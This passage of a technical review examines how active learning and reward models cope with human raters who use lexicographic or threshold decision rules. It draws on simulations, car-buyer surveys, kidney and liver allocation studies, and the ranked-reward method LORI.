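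Fitting a straight line to a curve shows how this can happen. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², with x between 0 and 1, but the learner assumes it is a straight line. If it were, the best places to measure would be the two ends, so the learner measures only there and fits y = x. The line that fits best over the whole range is y = x − 1/6, with an average squared error of 1/180. The learner's line has an average squared error of 1/30, six times as much. More measurements at the ends will never reveal this error, while measurements at random points would lead to the better line.

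The developer who fitted three equal weights to a lexicographic rater had the same problem, because every question compared a single merit with none.

Sloman and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 measurements each, in which the true relationship was quadratic. Adaptive measurements led to worse predictions than random ones when the learner assumed a straight line. When it assumed a quadratic or a cubic, adaptive measurements reduced the loss faster, though both methods eventually reached the same loss. The further the true curve was from any straight line, the larger the bias.

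They then simulated people choosing whether to accept a gamble that wins one amount or loses another. The learner assumed expected utility theory, with a single unknown parameter for how the value of money changes with the amount. The simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, with losses counting for up to twice as much as gains. The learner chose 100 questions from a pool of 200 gambles. On average over 1,000 simulations, it predicted choices across the whole pool systematically worse when it chose questions for their information gain than when it chose them at random. The bias generally grew with the misspecification, though less consistently than in the regressions. When the simulated people did follow expected utility theory, there was no bias and the learner learned faster with adaptive questions.

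The simulation is good evidence that active learning bias can affect preference learning. But the simulated raters still made trade-offs, so the result doesn't show how large the bias would be for raters with non-compensatory rules.

### Raters who follow decision trees

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) come closer to non-compensatory rules in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They consider choices such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. Some of their simulated raters score patients with a shallow decision tree, a short series of if-then tests. For example, a rater might consider whether a patient is over 50 but ignore the exact age. The learner instead assumes that raters score patients with a weighted sum of their features.

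The experiment compared random questions with two adaptive methods. One maximised information gain. The other, a form of uncertainty sampling, asked about the pair whose options had the closest estimated scores. Both chose each question from 1,000 randomly generated pairs. Each method was scored by the share of 1,000 new comparisons that the fitted weights predicted correctly, averaged over 50 simulated raters.

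When raters used weighted sums and made no mistakes, both adaptive methods beat random questions in every setting. With tree-based raters, this advantage nearly vanished. With many attributes, the information-gain method was marginally more accurate than random questions after 30 comparisons, but with few attributes, both adaptive methods tended to be about as accurate as random questions or less accurate.

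Keswani and colleagues also varied how wrong the learner's assumptions were. In one test, raters used weighted sums with some interactions, such as giving a patient's dependents more weight if the patient is young. Adaptive questions could still beat random ones when there were far fewer interactions than attributes. In another test, raters used attributes that the learner couldn't see, and the gap between adaptive and random questions shrank as more attributes were missing. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the two perform similarly when misspecification is large.

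These trees are harder for an additive model to fit than a lexicographic rule would be. They split on attributes and values drawn at random, so an attribute can help an option in one branch and hurt it in another, which no set of weights can reproduce. The result therefore applies more to raters with alternative sets of requirements than to lexicographic raters.

Ties may also have hidden some of the difference between the methods. A tree with four end points has only four possible scores, so two random options tie at least a quarter of the time. Taken literally, the formula for the raters' choices makes them pick the second option in every tie. A model that weights the differences between options can't predict these choices, whichever questions the learner asks.

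### Raters who change their rule

A model can also be wrong because it assumes that the rater's rule stays the same. Keswani and colleagues simulated raters who start by weighing every attribute and switch partway through to using only the most important one, as tired raters might well do. An additive model can represent either phase, the second with a single non-zero weight, but no single set of weights fits both.

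With five attributes and a rater who switched rules after ten questions, the information-gain method overtook random questions within another ten, on average. With ten attributes and a switch after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods were no better than random questions for the rest of the 50-question survey, and sometimes worse. The early answers had steered the learner towards questions that suited a rule the rater no longer used. Keswani and colleagues suggest that developers who know early answers are unstable discard some of them or give recent answers more weight.

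In a further test, the rater's weights varied around an average from one comparison to the next. Elimination by aspects is similar in that the rater's priorities can change each time. At almost every level of variation, adaptive questions did no better than random ones. But when the weights were fixed and the noise entered only after the rater had scored the options, the information-gain method beat random questions even when the noise was large. Developers can't use an error rate measured by repeating questions to tell which of these two situations applies.

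### Heuristic raters as a source of labels

In *Active learning with human heuristics*, Ravichandran, Sudarsanam and colleagues (2024) simulated people who sort cases into two classes, such as patients with and without a disease. They used 15 public datasets in which people routinely provide such labels. Some simulated raters tallied. Others used a fast-and-frugal tree, a non-compensatory rule that checks up to three attributes in order and can stop after any of them, so later attributes can't reverse the decision.

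With correct labels, uncertainty sampling gave an accuracy about 1.6 percentage points higher than random questions did, averaged over the datasets, the learning period and three kinds of classifier. When the labels came from heuristics, the advantage shrank to 0.3 points. With logistic regression, an additive model, uncertainty sampling did worse than random questions on one of the 15 datasets when the labels were correct, on four when the rater tallied, and on six when the rater used a tree.

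Some of the losses were larger. On a dataset of Indian liver patients labelled by a decision tree, logistic regression averaged 67.6% accuracy with random questions, 65.3% with uncertainty sampling, and 63.0% with a method that also favours typical cases.

Ravichandran and colleagues propose a method that favours cases that are both uncertain and unlike the rest, because the heuristics label such cases correctly more often. They report an overall improvement of 87% over the best alternative when heuristics provide the labels. That percentage compares how much each method improves accuracy over random questions, which is 0.6 percentage points for their method and 0.3 for the alternative.

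The larger problem for preference elicitation is that the accuracy figures appear to measure agreement with the true class of each case, not with the rater's rule. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, ought to copy a tree with three tests almost perfectly. Yet its average accuracy was 75% with labels from such trees and 87% with correct labels. That makes sense only if learning the rater's mistakes lowers the score.

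This is the right score for a medical diagnosis, but for a preference there may be no truth apart from what the rater wants. The cases where a heuristic disagrees with other methods are the ones that identify the heuristic, so a method that avoids those cases would make the developer's problem worse. If the developer regarded the lexicographic choice as an error, the method would tend to skip questions like the comparison of 100 with 011.

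The same objection applies to a 2025 follow-up, *A drop-out mechanism for active learning based on one-attribute heuristics*, which uses two active learning algorithms, two heuristics and ten datasets. The mechanism estimates how likely a rater who relies on one attribute is to mislabel a case, and withholds attributes that are likely to mislead. Hiding a job applicant's most eye-catching quality may well improve a prediction of performance, but if a rater puts harmlessness first, concealing whether an answer is harmful would only elicit a different preference.

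### Why the results differ

Adaptive questions were worse than random ones in the gamble simulation, about equal to them for most tree-based raters, and slightly better on average when heuristics generated the labels. Differences in design probably explain much of this variation.

The studies also differ in how they scored predictions. Sloman and colleagues used the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each choice, which penalises confident errors heavily. Keswani and colleagues and Ravichandran and colleagues mainly counted correct predictions. The two-candidate developer's model is 93% accurate, but if it allows for no mistakes, it gives zero probability to something the rater always does, so its logarithmic loss is infinite.

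The number of unknowns also matters. In the gamble simulation, the learner had 100 questions to estimate one parameter. Random questions were more than enough for that, so choosing questions efficiently could add little, and the bias remained. Keswani and colleagues fitted up to 16 weights with at most 50 questions. Efficient questions could still reduce the error from having little data, which may have offset some of the bias. If this is right, adaptive questions would look better early in a survey and worse later. Neither study separates these effects, so this is a conjecture.

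### Adding candidate rules

The most direct remedy is to include more rules in the model. In the regressions by Sloman and colleagues, the true function was quadratic. The cubic model had an unnecessary term, but it showed no active learning bias and still learned faster with adaptive measurements.

A longer list would also help the two-candidate developer. Suppose the developer adds the lexicographic order harmless, correct, short with a prior probability of only 1%, and splits the other 99% equally between the two sets of weights. The first four questions are the same as before. By then the weights 1, 1 and 1 have become unlikely, and 100 against 011 has the largest information gain, at 0.134 bits compared with 0.131 for the next best question. The developer asks it fifth, and the rater picks 100. If raters never make mistakes, this answer eliminates both sets of weights.

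The added rule has to make a different prediction from the rules already in the model. A lexicographic order with correctness first would not have helped, because it also predicts that the rater will choose 011.

Keswani and colleagues suggest combining linear and tree-based models, or allowing interactions by default and penalising those the data don't support. They didn't test either idea, and note that the main difficulty is choosing questions efficiently over a wider class of models. The class grows quickly with the number of attributes, and 15 attributes already give 105 possible pairwise interactions. The methods for distinguishing families of rules offer one way to choose questions when the list of families is longer, but they too work only if the list includes the right family.

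Sloman and colleagues suggest starting with a very flexible model, looking at what it finds, and then writing a simpler one. This loses some of the efficiency of adaptive questions, and the flexible model's parameters are harder to interpret. A developer who wants to know whether a rater treats harmlessness as a requirement would still have to work that out from the fitted surface.

### Assuming more noise

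If the developer assumes that raters make more mistakes than they do, each answer changes the probabilities less. Sloman and colleagues found that assuming a noise standard deviation ten times larger removed the bias in the regressions. In the gamble simulation, the bias also disappeared when the learner assumed that choices depended on the difference in value only a tenth as strongly as they did. In a third simulation, with yes-or-no outcomes and a curve that the model again took to be a line, assuming more noise reduced the bias but never eliminated it.

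Nearly all the benefit of making the learner less confident came from vaguer predictions rather than better questions. A logarithmic score penalises vague predictions less when they are wrong. Sloman and colleagues tested this by repeating the regressions with more assumed noise while keeping the measurements that the confident learner had chosen. The bias fell by almost as much as when the less confident learner chose its own measurements.

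The same thing happens in the two-candidate example if the developer assumes that raters make mistakes 40% of the time instead of 10%. After ten answers, the probability of the weights 1.5, 1 and 1 is 86% instead of 99.7%. The model now predicts a 40% chance that the rater chooses 100 over 011, which lowers the loss on that comparison from 2.30 to 0.92. But this helps little if the developer will train an assistant on the scores, because the model still ranks the harmful answer first and the information gain of the missing question is still zero.

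### Criteria that allow for a wrong model

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, try to choose better questions instead. They start by splitting a model's average squared error into three parts. Write f* for the truth, f̄ for the best model in the class and f̂ for the model that the learner has fitted. Then, averaged over the cases to be predicted,

(f̂ − f*)² = (f̄ − f*)² + (f̂ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄).

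The first term is the error of the best available model, which no choice of questions can reduce. The second is the error from failing to find that model. The third depends on whether the two errors point in the same direction and reinforce each other, or point in opposite directions and partly cancel. For the straight line fitted at its two ends, the terms are 1/180, 1/36 and 0, which add up to the 1/30 above.

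Their simpler criterion multiplies a question's information gain by a factor that is larger if the question makes the whole set more like the cases to be predicted. A fuller version trains a second model to fit the same answers while disagreeing with the main one, and adds a factor that favours questions on which the two disagree. This factor is meant to find places where correcting the main model would also offset the misspecification. But it uses only the size of the disagreement, not its direction, so it doesn't directly show whether the errors reinforce each other or cancel.

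Tang and colleagues tested both criteria on fitting a line to a quadratic, locating sound sources, and timing blood samples after a drug dose. When the model was wrong, the fuller version had the lowest error in all three tests. In the last two, it also chose the least representative questions of any method, so the questions' resemblance to the target cases can't fully explain its lower error. The method has settings that affect one another, and Tang and colleagues leave a principled way of choosing them to future work.

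None of these tests involves raters or choices. Both criteria, in their standard form, would also fail in the two-candidate example, because each multiplies the information gain by another term and the gain for 100 against 011 is zero. The question therefore scores zero however representative it is, and the developer passes it over as long as some other question has a positive score. Tang and colleagues note that other measures of informativeness could replace information gain.

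### Random questions and checks on predictions

Sloman and colleagues also recommend including some exploratory questions and checking whether the model is misspecified, but they don't try either remedy in their simulations. Random questions can include comparisons that every candidate gets wrong. Whether a few are enough depends on how rare those comparisons are. If three questions in a survey of 30 are drawn at random from the 28 pairs, the chance that 100 against 011 is among them is about 10%. If the developer draws only from the nine pairs in which each answer has some merit that the other lacks, the chance rises to 30%.

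The developer also has to notice when an answer conflicts with the model. If the model assumes an error rate, a surprising choice counts as a slip in the Bayesian update, as the example showed. The developer can catch these conflicts by setting some questions aside, predicting the answers, and comparing the predictions with the rater's choices.

Overall accuracy is a weak test for this purpose. If the rater really makes mistakes in one comparison in ten, the true rule would agree with 90% of the rater's answers over all 28 pairs, and the weights 1.5, 1 and 1 would agree with 84%. In 20 random held-out questions, the true rule would match 18 answers on average and the weights about 17, a difference too small for a developer to detect.

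Repeating the right question a few times works much better. If the developer asks 100 against 011 five times, the lexicographic rater will usually pick 100 four or five times. A rater with weights 1.5, 1 and 1 and a 10% error rate has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of picking it that often. The developer should spread the repetitions through the survey, or the rater may remember the previous answer.

To choose a question that reveals the error, a developer needs some idea of what rule the rater might be using instead, such as putting one attribute above all the others combined. A developer with that idea could also have added the rule to the list of candidates. Random held-out questions can reveal the same error without such a guess, but they require far more answers.

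## Experiments with car buyers and on kidney allocation

Most of the evidence on which decision rules people use comes from shoppers. It is harder to interpret than simulation results because researchers don't know a real person's rule in advance, so they can't check their estimates against it.

### What car buyers said

Interviews with 38 car buyers led Dzyabura to disjunctions of conjunctions. The buyers went through 100 real cars and explained which they would consider. Independent judges, who did not know what the researchers expected, then watched the recordings and classified 76% of the buyers as using non-compensatory rules. Most buyers (89%) averaged under five seconds per car.

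That speed is consistent with checking a few requirements, although five seconds is also long enough to weigh two or three familiar attributes. The 76% figure assumes that people explained their choices accurately. A buyer who says they would never buy a minivan might still buy one at half the usual price, and the interviews did not test this.

### The satellite-navigation study

Dzyabura also reports a larger study that compared several rules on the same people's answers about handheld satellite navigation devices. Each device had 16 attributes with two levels each, such as a colour or monochrome screen. German consumers saw 32 devices and said which they would consider. After some brain-teasers to clear their memory, they judged another 32. To encourage honest answers, everyone who finished was entered in a lottery for one of the devices they had said they would consider. After the researchers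 dropped people who would consider all of the devices or none, 580 remained across five versions of the task.

Dzyabura fitted each model to the first 32 answers and used it to predict the second 32. The table gives results for the main version of the task, using the fitting method that predicted more answers correctly for each rule. The last column is the share of the uncertainty about people's answers that the model removed.

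| Model | Answers predicted correctly | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 77.5% | 0% |
| Conjunctive | 77.7% | 6.2% |
| Additive | 80.6% | 23.0% |
| Disjunction of conjunctions | 82.2% | 34.6% |

On average, the disjunctions correctly predicted about half an answer more out of 32 than the additive model did. The difference is statistically significant with this fitting method but narrowly misses significance with the other method Dzyabura tried. The disjunctions' lead in the last column is clearer, partly because the additive model predicted too few acceptances.

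These results are weak evidence that people use several alternative sets of requirements. One of the two fitting methods gave 93% of respondents a single set, which is an ordinary conjunctive rule. But the ordinary conjunctive model in the table did worse than the additive one, so the difference between the disjunctive and conjunctive results must come largely from how Dzyabura fitted the models. The disjunctions could use at most four aspects per set, and the fitting favoured sets that also suited other respondents. Without the limits on complexity, correct predictions fell to 80.4% with one method and 75.7% with the other.

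Dzyabura offers two explanations for this and says the data cannot rule out either. People may really use simple rules, or simple models may predict better because they are less likely to fit noise in the data. Fitting noise is a serious risk when 32 answers are used to choose among 34,112 possible sets of requirements.

The wording of the task also changed the apparent rule. People who marked only the devices they would consider chose 4.3 on average, and none needed a second set of requirements. People who marked only the devices they would reject kept 10.6 on average, and 9.8% needed a second set. A developer could get different rules from the same raters by asking "which of these are acceptable?" instead of "which of these are unacceptable?"

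The additive model predicted survey answers almost as accurately as the disjunctions did, but it predicted the opposite effect for a change that a company might make. Dzyabura asked what would happen if a manufacturer switched a device's brand from Magellan to Garmin and charged $50 more. The disjunctions predicted that more people would consider the device, because 12% of respondents screened on brand and most of those insisted on Garmin. The additive model predicted that fewer people would consider it, because 54% of respondents slightly preferred Magellan.

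### The car survey

Dzyabura and Hauser tested their adaptive questionnaire on people in 2009, as part of a survey by a large American car manufacturer. Dzyabura reports that the test involved 872 adults interested in buying a new vehicle within two years. The profiles had eight attributes and 53 aspects: 21 brands, nine body styles, seven prices, five levels of fuel efficiency, two engine types, and three levels each of engine power, quality and crash safety.

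Each person built a car they would consider and then judged 29 calibration profiles, which the researchers used to fit the models. The algorithm chose about half of these adaptively. The rest were market-based, drawn from the 50 best-selling vehicles. After a task to clear their memory, people judged 29 market-based validation profiles, which the researchers used to test the predictions.

Some profiles appeared in both sets, and people gave the same answer to them 90.5% of the time. People accepted only 18% of the validation profiles, and someone who said yes at random at that rate would agree with themselves on about 70% of repeats, so the 90.5% is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. If every answer has the same independent chance of being a slip, 90.5% agreement implies a slip rate of 5%. The algorithm used a slip rate of 1% to choose questions, so it probably gave the answers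 too much weight.

Low acceptance also makes the share of correct predictions a poor measure. A model that always predicted "no" was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the conjunctive model fitted to adaptive questions. Dzyabura therefore relies mainly on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from what people did. If a model predicts yes with probability r, the divergence for that profile is log₂(1/r) bits when the person says yes and log₂(1/(1 − r)) bits when the person says no. The average over profiles is zero for perfect prediction. When a model predicts only yes or no, the calculation uses the share of yes predictions and the share of no predictions that were right.

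Suppose a person accepts five of 29 cars. A model that always predicts "no" is right 83% of the time, with a divergence of 0.66 bits. Another model predicts "yes" for five cars and is right about three of them, and predicts "no" for the other 24 and is right about 22. Its accuracy is only slightly higher, at 86%, but its divergence is 0.51 bits.

The table gives the average divergence for each combination of questions and model in the survey. The additive model estimated each person's weights and pulled them towards the average of all respondents.

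| Calibration questions | Conjunctive model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, about 14.5 per person | 0.475 | 0.537 |
| Market-based, about 14.5 per person | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| All 29 | 0.451 | 0.560 |

Random predictions that matched each person's acceptance rate scored 0.562, so the best result in the table removed about a fifth of the uncertainty.

### Why the best questions depended on the model

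Adaptive questions helped the conjunctive model but hurt the additive one. The algorithm chose them to find out whether particular aspects were acceptable, and the answers give little information about how much weight a person gives each aspect. The additive model may also have learned too lenient a cut-off from these answers, because the algorithm selected profiles that a person was about equally likely to accept or reject, while people rejected most of the validation profiles. Dzyabura doesn't test this possibility.

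The two models tied when the survey used market-based questions. Additive scores can reproduce conjunctive approvals, so we would expect a tie even if every buyer used a conjunctive rule. Dzyabura suggests that identifying conjunctive rules may require questions designed for them. That may be right, but questions designed for one model also give it an advantage. The survey had no adaptive questions designed for the additive model, so we can't tell how well that model would have done with them.

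Dzyabura uses the results for all 29 questions as the strongest evidence that buyers are non-compensatory. The conjunctive model scored 0.560 and the additive model 0.451, a highly significant difference. But the additive model did worse with all 29 answers than with the market-based half, and barely better than random prediction. Dzyabura suggests that the additive model, which has 53 parameters, overfits the data. Overfitting normally shrinks as data are added, however, so the mixture of questions probably caused some of the poor performance. The conjunctive model's lead is much smaller when compared with the additive model's best score, 0.512.

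The conjunctive model also started from earlier data on which brands buyers tend to consider together and from managers' judgments that some combinations, such as a Porsche pickup, would be unacceptable, whereas the additive model had only the averages from the survey. Some of the conjunctive model's lead may come from this extra information rather than from a better description of how people decide.

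### Why better prediction does not prove recovery

Dzyabura and Hauser could compare each estimated rule with the rater's true rule only in the simulations. In the car survey, they could only compare predicted answers with actual answers, and a model can predict answers well even when its rule is wrong.

The survey asked too few questions to determine a respondent's complete rule. Building an acceptable car shows that eight aspects are acceptable, one for each attribute, and leaves 45 unknown. If each of these were equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable, there would be 45 bits of uncertainty, and 29 yes-or-no answers can remove at most 29 bits. The remaining information had to come from the starting probabilities. Dzyabura reports that a thirtieth question would still have provided substantial information for 99% of respondents.

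Counting the fitted rules can overstate how many buyers reject a brand. According to those rules, 97% of respondents ruled out Buick, yet Dzyabura also writes that roughly half of American consumers would not consider one. The two figures may come from different kinds of question, but the way the rules are fitted could also produce such a gap. If one buyer in five would accept a certain brand and the survey never asks about it, the best guess for each buyer is that they reject it. Those guesses are right 80% of the time, but counting them suggests that every buyer rejects the brand.

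Validation can also fail to distinguish between rules when attributes occur together. Suppose every pickup in the validation set has poor mileage. A buyer who rejects pickups and a buyer who rejects poor mileage will both turn down all of them. A developer who confuses the two rules will still predict these answers perfectly, and will discover the mistake only when an efficient pickup appears. Market-based profiles are especially likely to have this problem because they resemble cars that manufacturers already sell.

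The survey supports a narrower conclusion, that for predicting which cars people will consider, about 14 questions chosen for a conjunctive model were more useful to that model than about 14 market-based ones. This extends the result from the simulations to people who make mistakes and may not use conjunctive rules at all. When Dzyabura sorted respondents by their estimated rules, one of the four main groups was "likely" compensatory. Searching for a second set of requirements didn't help. It raised the divergence slightly, from 0.452 to 0.459, though the survey was not designed for that search.

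### When additive models do as well or better

Other studies are less favourable to non-compensatory models. In *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences*, Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich (2009) compared a lexicographic model with a standard additive one in an online study where people rated products in one task and ranked them in another. The lexicographic model predicted rankings better than ratings, but overall it predicted new answers less accurately than the additive model.

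The difference between the tasks makes sense because ranking encourages people to compare products one attribute at a time, while rating requires an overall judgment of one product. Raters who score an assistant's answers from 1 to 10 might likewise use a different rule from raters who pick the better of two.

Dieckmann and colleagues found that lexicographic strategies were better at predicting a "considerable minority" of participants, a difference between people that an average can hide. They conclude that the lexicographic method won't replace the standard tools but can help researchers study how people and situations differ.

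Ding, Gaskin and Hauser (2009) also found mixed results when they reviewed studies on how people decide which products to consider. Non-compensatory models performed better in some studies, but in others the researchers could not reject compensatory models. The studies differed in how complex the products were, how researchers measured consideration, and whether participants had a financial reason to answer truthfully.

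Estimates of the use of non-compensatory rules vary across these studies. The interviews put it at 76%, and Kohli and Jedidi's laptop study put it at two-thirds, though its test favoured lexicographic rules. Dieckmann and colleagues found that only a minority used them. The true rate probably varies with the task, because people screening 100 cars have more reason to take shortcuts than people ranking a few products. None of the participants in these studies were judging text written by an AI system.

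### How people choose between kidney patients

Research on kidney allocation is closer to how developers train reward models, because participants choose between two options. They see descriptions of two patients and decide who should get the only available kidney. Keswani and colleagues interviewed people about such decisions in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Cousins and colleagues report that many of these participants used thresholds. Some, for example, cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted the attributes that favoured each patient. One participant worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might rank priorities differently.

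Cousins and colleagues designed a model to capture such habits. In the first stage, an editing rule turns each attribute into a score. For example, a threshold rule might give a patient 0 points for having no dependents and 1 point for having one or more. In the second stage, another rule combines the scores and picks a patient.

They justify the model with axioms about the probability that a person picks one option over another:

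- Complementarity means that the order of presentation makes no difference. If a person picks A over B 70% of the time, they pick B over A 30% of the time.
- Weak transitivity means that the probability of picking A over C depends only on the probabilities for A over B and B over C, and varies smoothly with them.
- Codomain span means that for any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there is some other option that the first would beat with exactly that probability.
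- Noninteractive compositionality means that the effect of changing two attributes together follows from the effects of changing each alone.

From these, Cousins and colleagues prove that the probability must have the form

P(A over B) = σ(Σ [hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ)]).

Here Aᵢ is patient A's level on attribute i, hᵢ is the editing rule for that attribute, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns a difference in total score into a probability. If every hᵢ is a straight line and σ is the logistic curve, this is the additive Bradley-Terry model. A weaker version of the last axiom lets some attributes change the editing rules for others. For example, years of life gained might matter only for patients without dependents.

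The model is therefore additive after editing the attributes. It can represent shortcuts in how people read each attribute, but strength on one edited attribute can still compensate for weakness on another.

The axioms also exclude a lexicographic rater who errs on one comparison in ten. This rater picks 100 over 010 with probability 0.9, 010 over 110 with probability 0.1, and 100 over 110 with probability 0.1. The rater also picks 100 over 000 with probability 0.9 and 000 over 010 with probability 0.1, but picks 100 over 010 with probability 0.9. Weak transitivity requires the third probability to be the same in both cases because the first two are. They also exclude a rater who never errs, because the proof shows that weak transitivity and codomain span are incompatible with choices made with certainty.

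### How accurate the two-stage model was

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on data from two existing studies, with 15 and 40 participants. The first study described patients by dependents, decades of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day and past crimes. The second used elderly dependents, years of life gained, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity. After removing repeated questions and inattentive sessions, they had about 383 answers per participant in the first study and 330 in the second. They fitted a separate model to each participant on 70% of the answers, used it to predict the other 30%, and repeated this 20 times with different splits.

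They also simulated five raters with known heuristics. Two considered one attribute at a time, one tallied, and two added up points after applying thresholds or diminishing returns to some attributes. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Additive (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
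| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

(Cousins and colleagues tried two ways of training the two-stage model. The table shows the one that did slightly better in the second study.)

The two-stage model and the additive one performed almost equally well on real people's choices. The participants may still have had thresholds. In the first study, each patient had zero, one or two dependents. A person who cares only whether a patient has any dependents will choose differently from one who counts them mainly when one patient has one and the other has two. With patients drawn at random, that happens in two pairs out of nine, and even then the other attributes may decide the choice. A straight line can therefore approximate a threshold well enough to predict most choices. With so few levels, the data also don't meet the codomain span axiom, so the theorem motivates the model here but doesn't prove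 that it must apply.

For one participant, the two-stage model assigned a large step between zero dependents and one, and a much smaller step between one and two. In this model, life gained mattered only for patients with no dependents, and past crimes hardly mattered. The additive model gave the most weight to dependents and alcohol and little to crimes, but it did not capture the threshold at one dependent. The two-stage model was 78% accurate and the additive model 76%, with standard deviations of 4 or 5 points across the 20 splits. The participant's choices therefore only weakly favour the two-stage model, and the paper does not mention anyone asking the participant whether its account was right.

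The simulated raters provide better evidence that the method recovers decision rules, because their rules are known. One of them gave a patient one point for having dependents and another for having waited more than six years. The fitted editing rules showed a jump at each threshold. The additive model gave only a slope for each attribute, which does not show the thresholds.

Recovering the first stage does not recover the whole rule, however. For the second stage, Cousins and colleagues averaged the edited scores. When a simulated rater decides by dependents first and uses other attributes only to break ties, the model can imitate this by giving dependents a very large step, which leaves the same ambiguity as in the laptop study.

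Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that their axioms describe a somewhat idealised person. Real people sometimes choose inconsistently, or choose differently when the options are reordered. A model that smooths out these inconsistencies may be closer to what people would want on reflection, or it may be wrong about how they decide. The researchers leave this question open and say that user studies still have to test whether people understand and trust the fitted models.

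### What choices, explanations and process records can show

A developer can use choices to tell two rules apart only if the rules disagree on the options shown. For example, the options could be two patients who are identical except that one has one dependent and the other has two. A person with a threshold should have no preference between them, while a person who counts dependents should favour the patient with two.

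People's explanations can suggest which options to test. Without the interviews, a researcher might never have thought to test whether one dependent counts as much as two. Explanations can also show why people choose as they do, such as whether they reject harmful answers on principle or because those answers tend to be bad in other ways. But people don't always follow the rules they state. Dzyabura cites earlier work in which respondents often chose products with features they had called unacceptable. A newer method asks people to write instructions to a friend who will shop for them. It looks more promising because a careless instruction could get them the wrong product.

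Process tracing records what people look at, in what order and for how long, by tracking their eyes or making them click to reveal each attribute. If a rater picks 100 over 011 after looking only at harmlessness, they can't have tallied all three attributes. But an additive rater with weights of 4, 2 and 1 could stop at the same point, because correctness and brevity together are worth only 3. The records show what information a person used, but not what the person would accept in exchange for it. Collecting them is expensive, and having to click to see each attribute may change how people decide.

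Response times are easier to record, but they added little in the kidney studies. Cousins and colleagues tested a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up over time until it reaches a threshold and triggers a decision. It was the only model that used response times, and its accuracy was 89% in the first study and 88% in the second, no better than the additive model's.

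## Learning reward models from raters who use these rules

The kidney studies end with a description of how each person chooses. A developer also has to turn raters' answers into a reward that can train a system. This raises two problems that the car surveys didn't have: the options are pieces of text with no list of attributes, and the answers usually come from many raters whose rules may differ.

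### Several rewards in order of priority

Hüyük and colleagues, who constructed the noisy cycle described earlier, also offer a way to learn from raters with ranked priorities. Lexicographically ordered reward inference (LORI) replaces the single reward with a ranked list, r₁, r₂ and so on. On each reward, option x can be significantly better than option y, significantly worse, or not significantly different. If x leads by d, the probabilities are

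P(better) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(d − ε))

P(worse) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(−d − ε))

P(not different) = 1 − P(better) − P(worse).

Here α is the rater's consistency and ε is the tolerance. A lead is more likely than not to count as significant only if it exceeds ε. The rater turns to the second reward only if the first shows no significant difference, so with two rewards

P(x over y) = P₁(better) + P₁(not different) × P₂(better).

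A third reward adds another term for the case where the first two both show no difference. With one reward and a tolerance of zero, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose a rater compares quality first and brevity second, with α = 5 and ε = 1 for both. Answer A leads by 0.5 on quality and B leads by 3 on brevity. The difference in quality has a 92% chance of not counting, in which case the rater almost always picks B for its brevity, so A is picked only 8% of the time. If A's lead on quality grows to 2, the rater picks A 99% of the time, however brief B is. Under Bradley-Terry, enough extra brevity would always make B the more likely choice.

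If no reward shows a significant difference, the rater has no preference. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets rarely allow indifference, because it seems to convey no useful information about the two answers. For a rater with tolerances, it would be very informative, since it shows which differences are too small to matter. If raters can't report indifference, the developer sees only seemingly random choices between such answers.

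LORI learns the rewards, their order and the tolerances together, by maximum likelihood. It does not choose the comparisons it learns from. The formula gives each possible answer a probability, so a developer could in principle use it to calculate information gain, but Hüyük and colleagues don't try this.

### A simulated expert on cancer treatment

Hüyük and colleagues first tested LORI on a simulated expert with known priorities, who compared courses of chemotherapy. The first priority was to keep the patient's average white blood cell count at or above a threshold of 5, and the second was to shrink the tumour. The courses came from simulated clinicians who followed the best policy half the time and otherwise chose at random whether to treat.

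LORI learned two ranked rewards from 1,000 comparisons. Two other methods each learned a single reward, one from the same comparisons and the other from the clinicians' treatment records. Hüyük and colleagues then trained a treatment policy on what each method had learned.

| Learned from | Expert's new choices predicted | Policy preferred to the clinicians' |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment records, one reward | 88.1% | 65.6% |
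| Comparisons, one reward | 89.1% | 65.7% |
| Comparisons, two ranked rewards | 92.4% | 71.5% |

The best possible policy beat the clinicians' policy 75.1% of the time. The ranked rewards therefore closed more than half of the remaining gap, although results varied considerably across the five runs. In direct comparisons, the policy learned from ranked rewards beat the one learned from a single reward 68.9% of the time, plus or minus 15 points.

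This expert answered according to LORI's own formula, so the test doesn't show how LORI performs with a rater who uses another rule. Hüyük and colleagues also tested the most obvious alternative, an expert who trades blood count against tumour size. For that expert, the single reward predicted 97.0% of choices and the ranked rewards predicted 96.9%. Allowing for a priority order barely reduced accuracy when there was none, because the two-reward model includes the single reward as a special case.

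Training on ranked rewards requires a different kind of reinforcement learning. Hüyük and colleagues used an algorithm that accepts several objectives in order of priority, with thresholds. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes standard language model training as optimising a single number.

### A priority of 65 days

The second experiment used real decisions about who received donated livers in the United States in 2019, with about 2.45 million comparisons between pairings of a patient and an organ. Hüyük and colleagues described each pairing by two estimates, need and benefit. Need depends on how long the patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit is the number of days the transplant would add to the patient's life.

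The single reward gave 0.0137 points per day of need and 0.0086 per day of benefit. Under this reward, a patient who is 65 days needier loses priority to one who would gain about 104 more days from the organ. LORI's first reward depended almost entirely on need and its second almost entirely on benefit. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that no difference in benefit can outweigh a need gap above 65 days.

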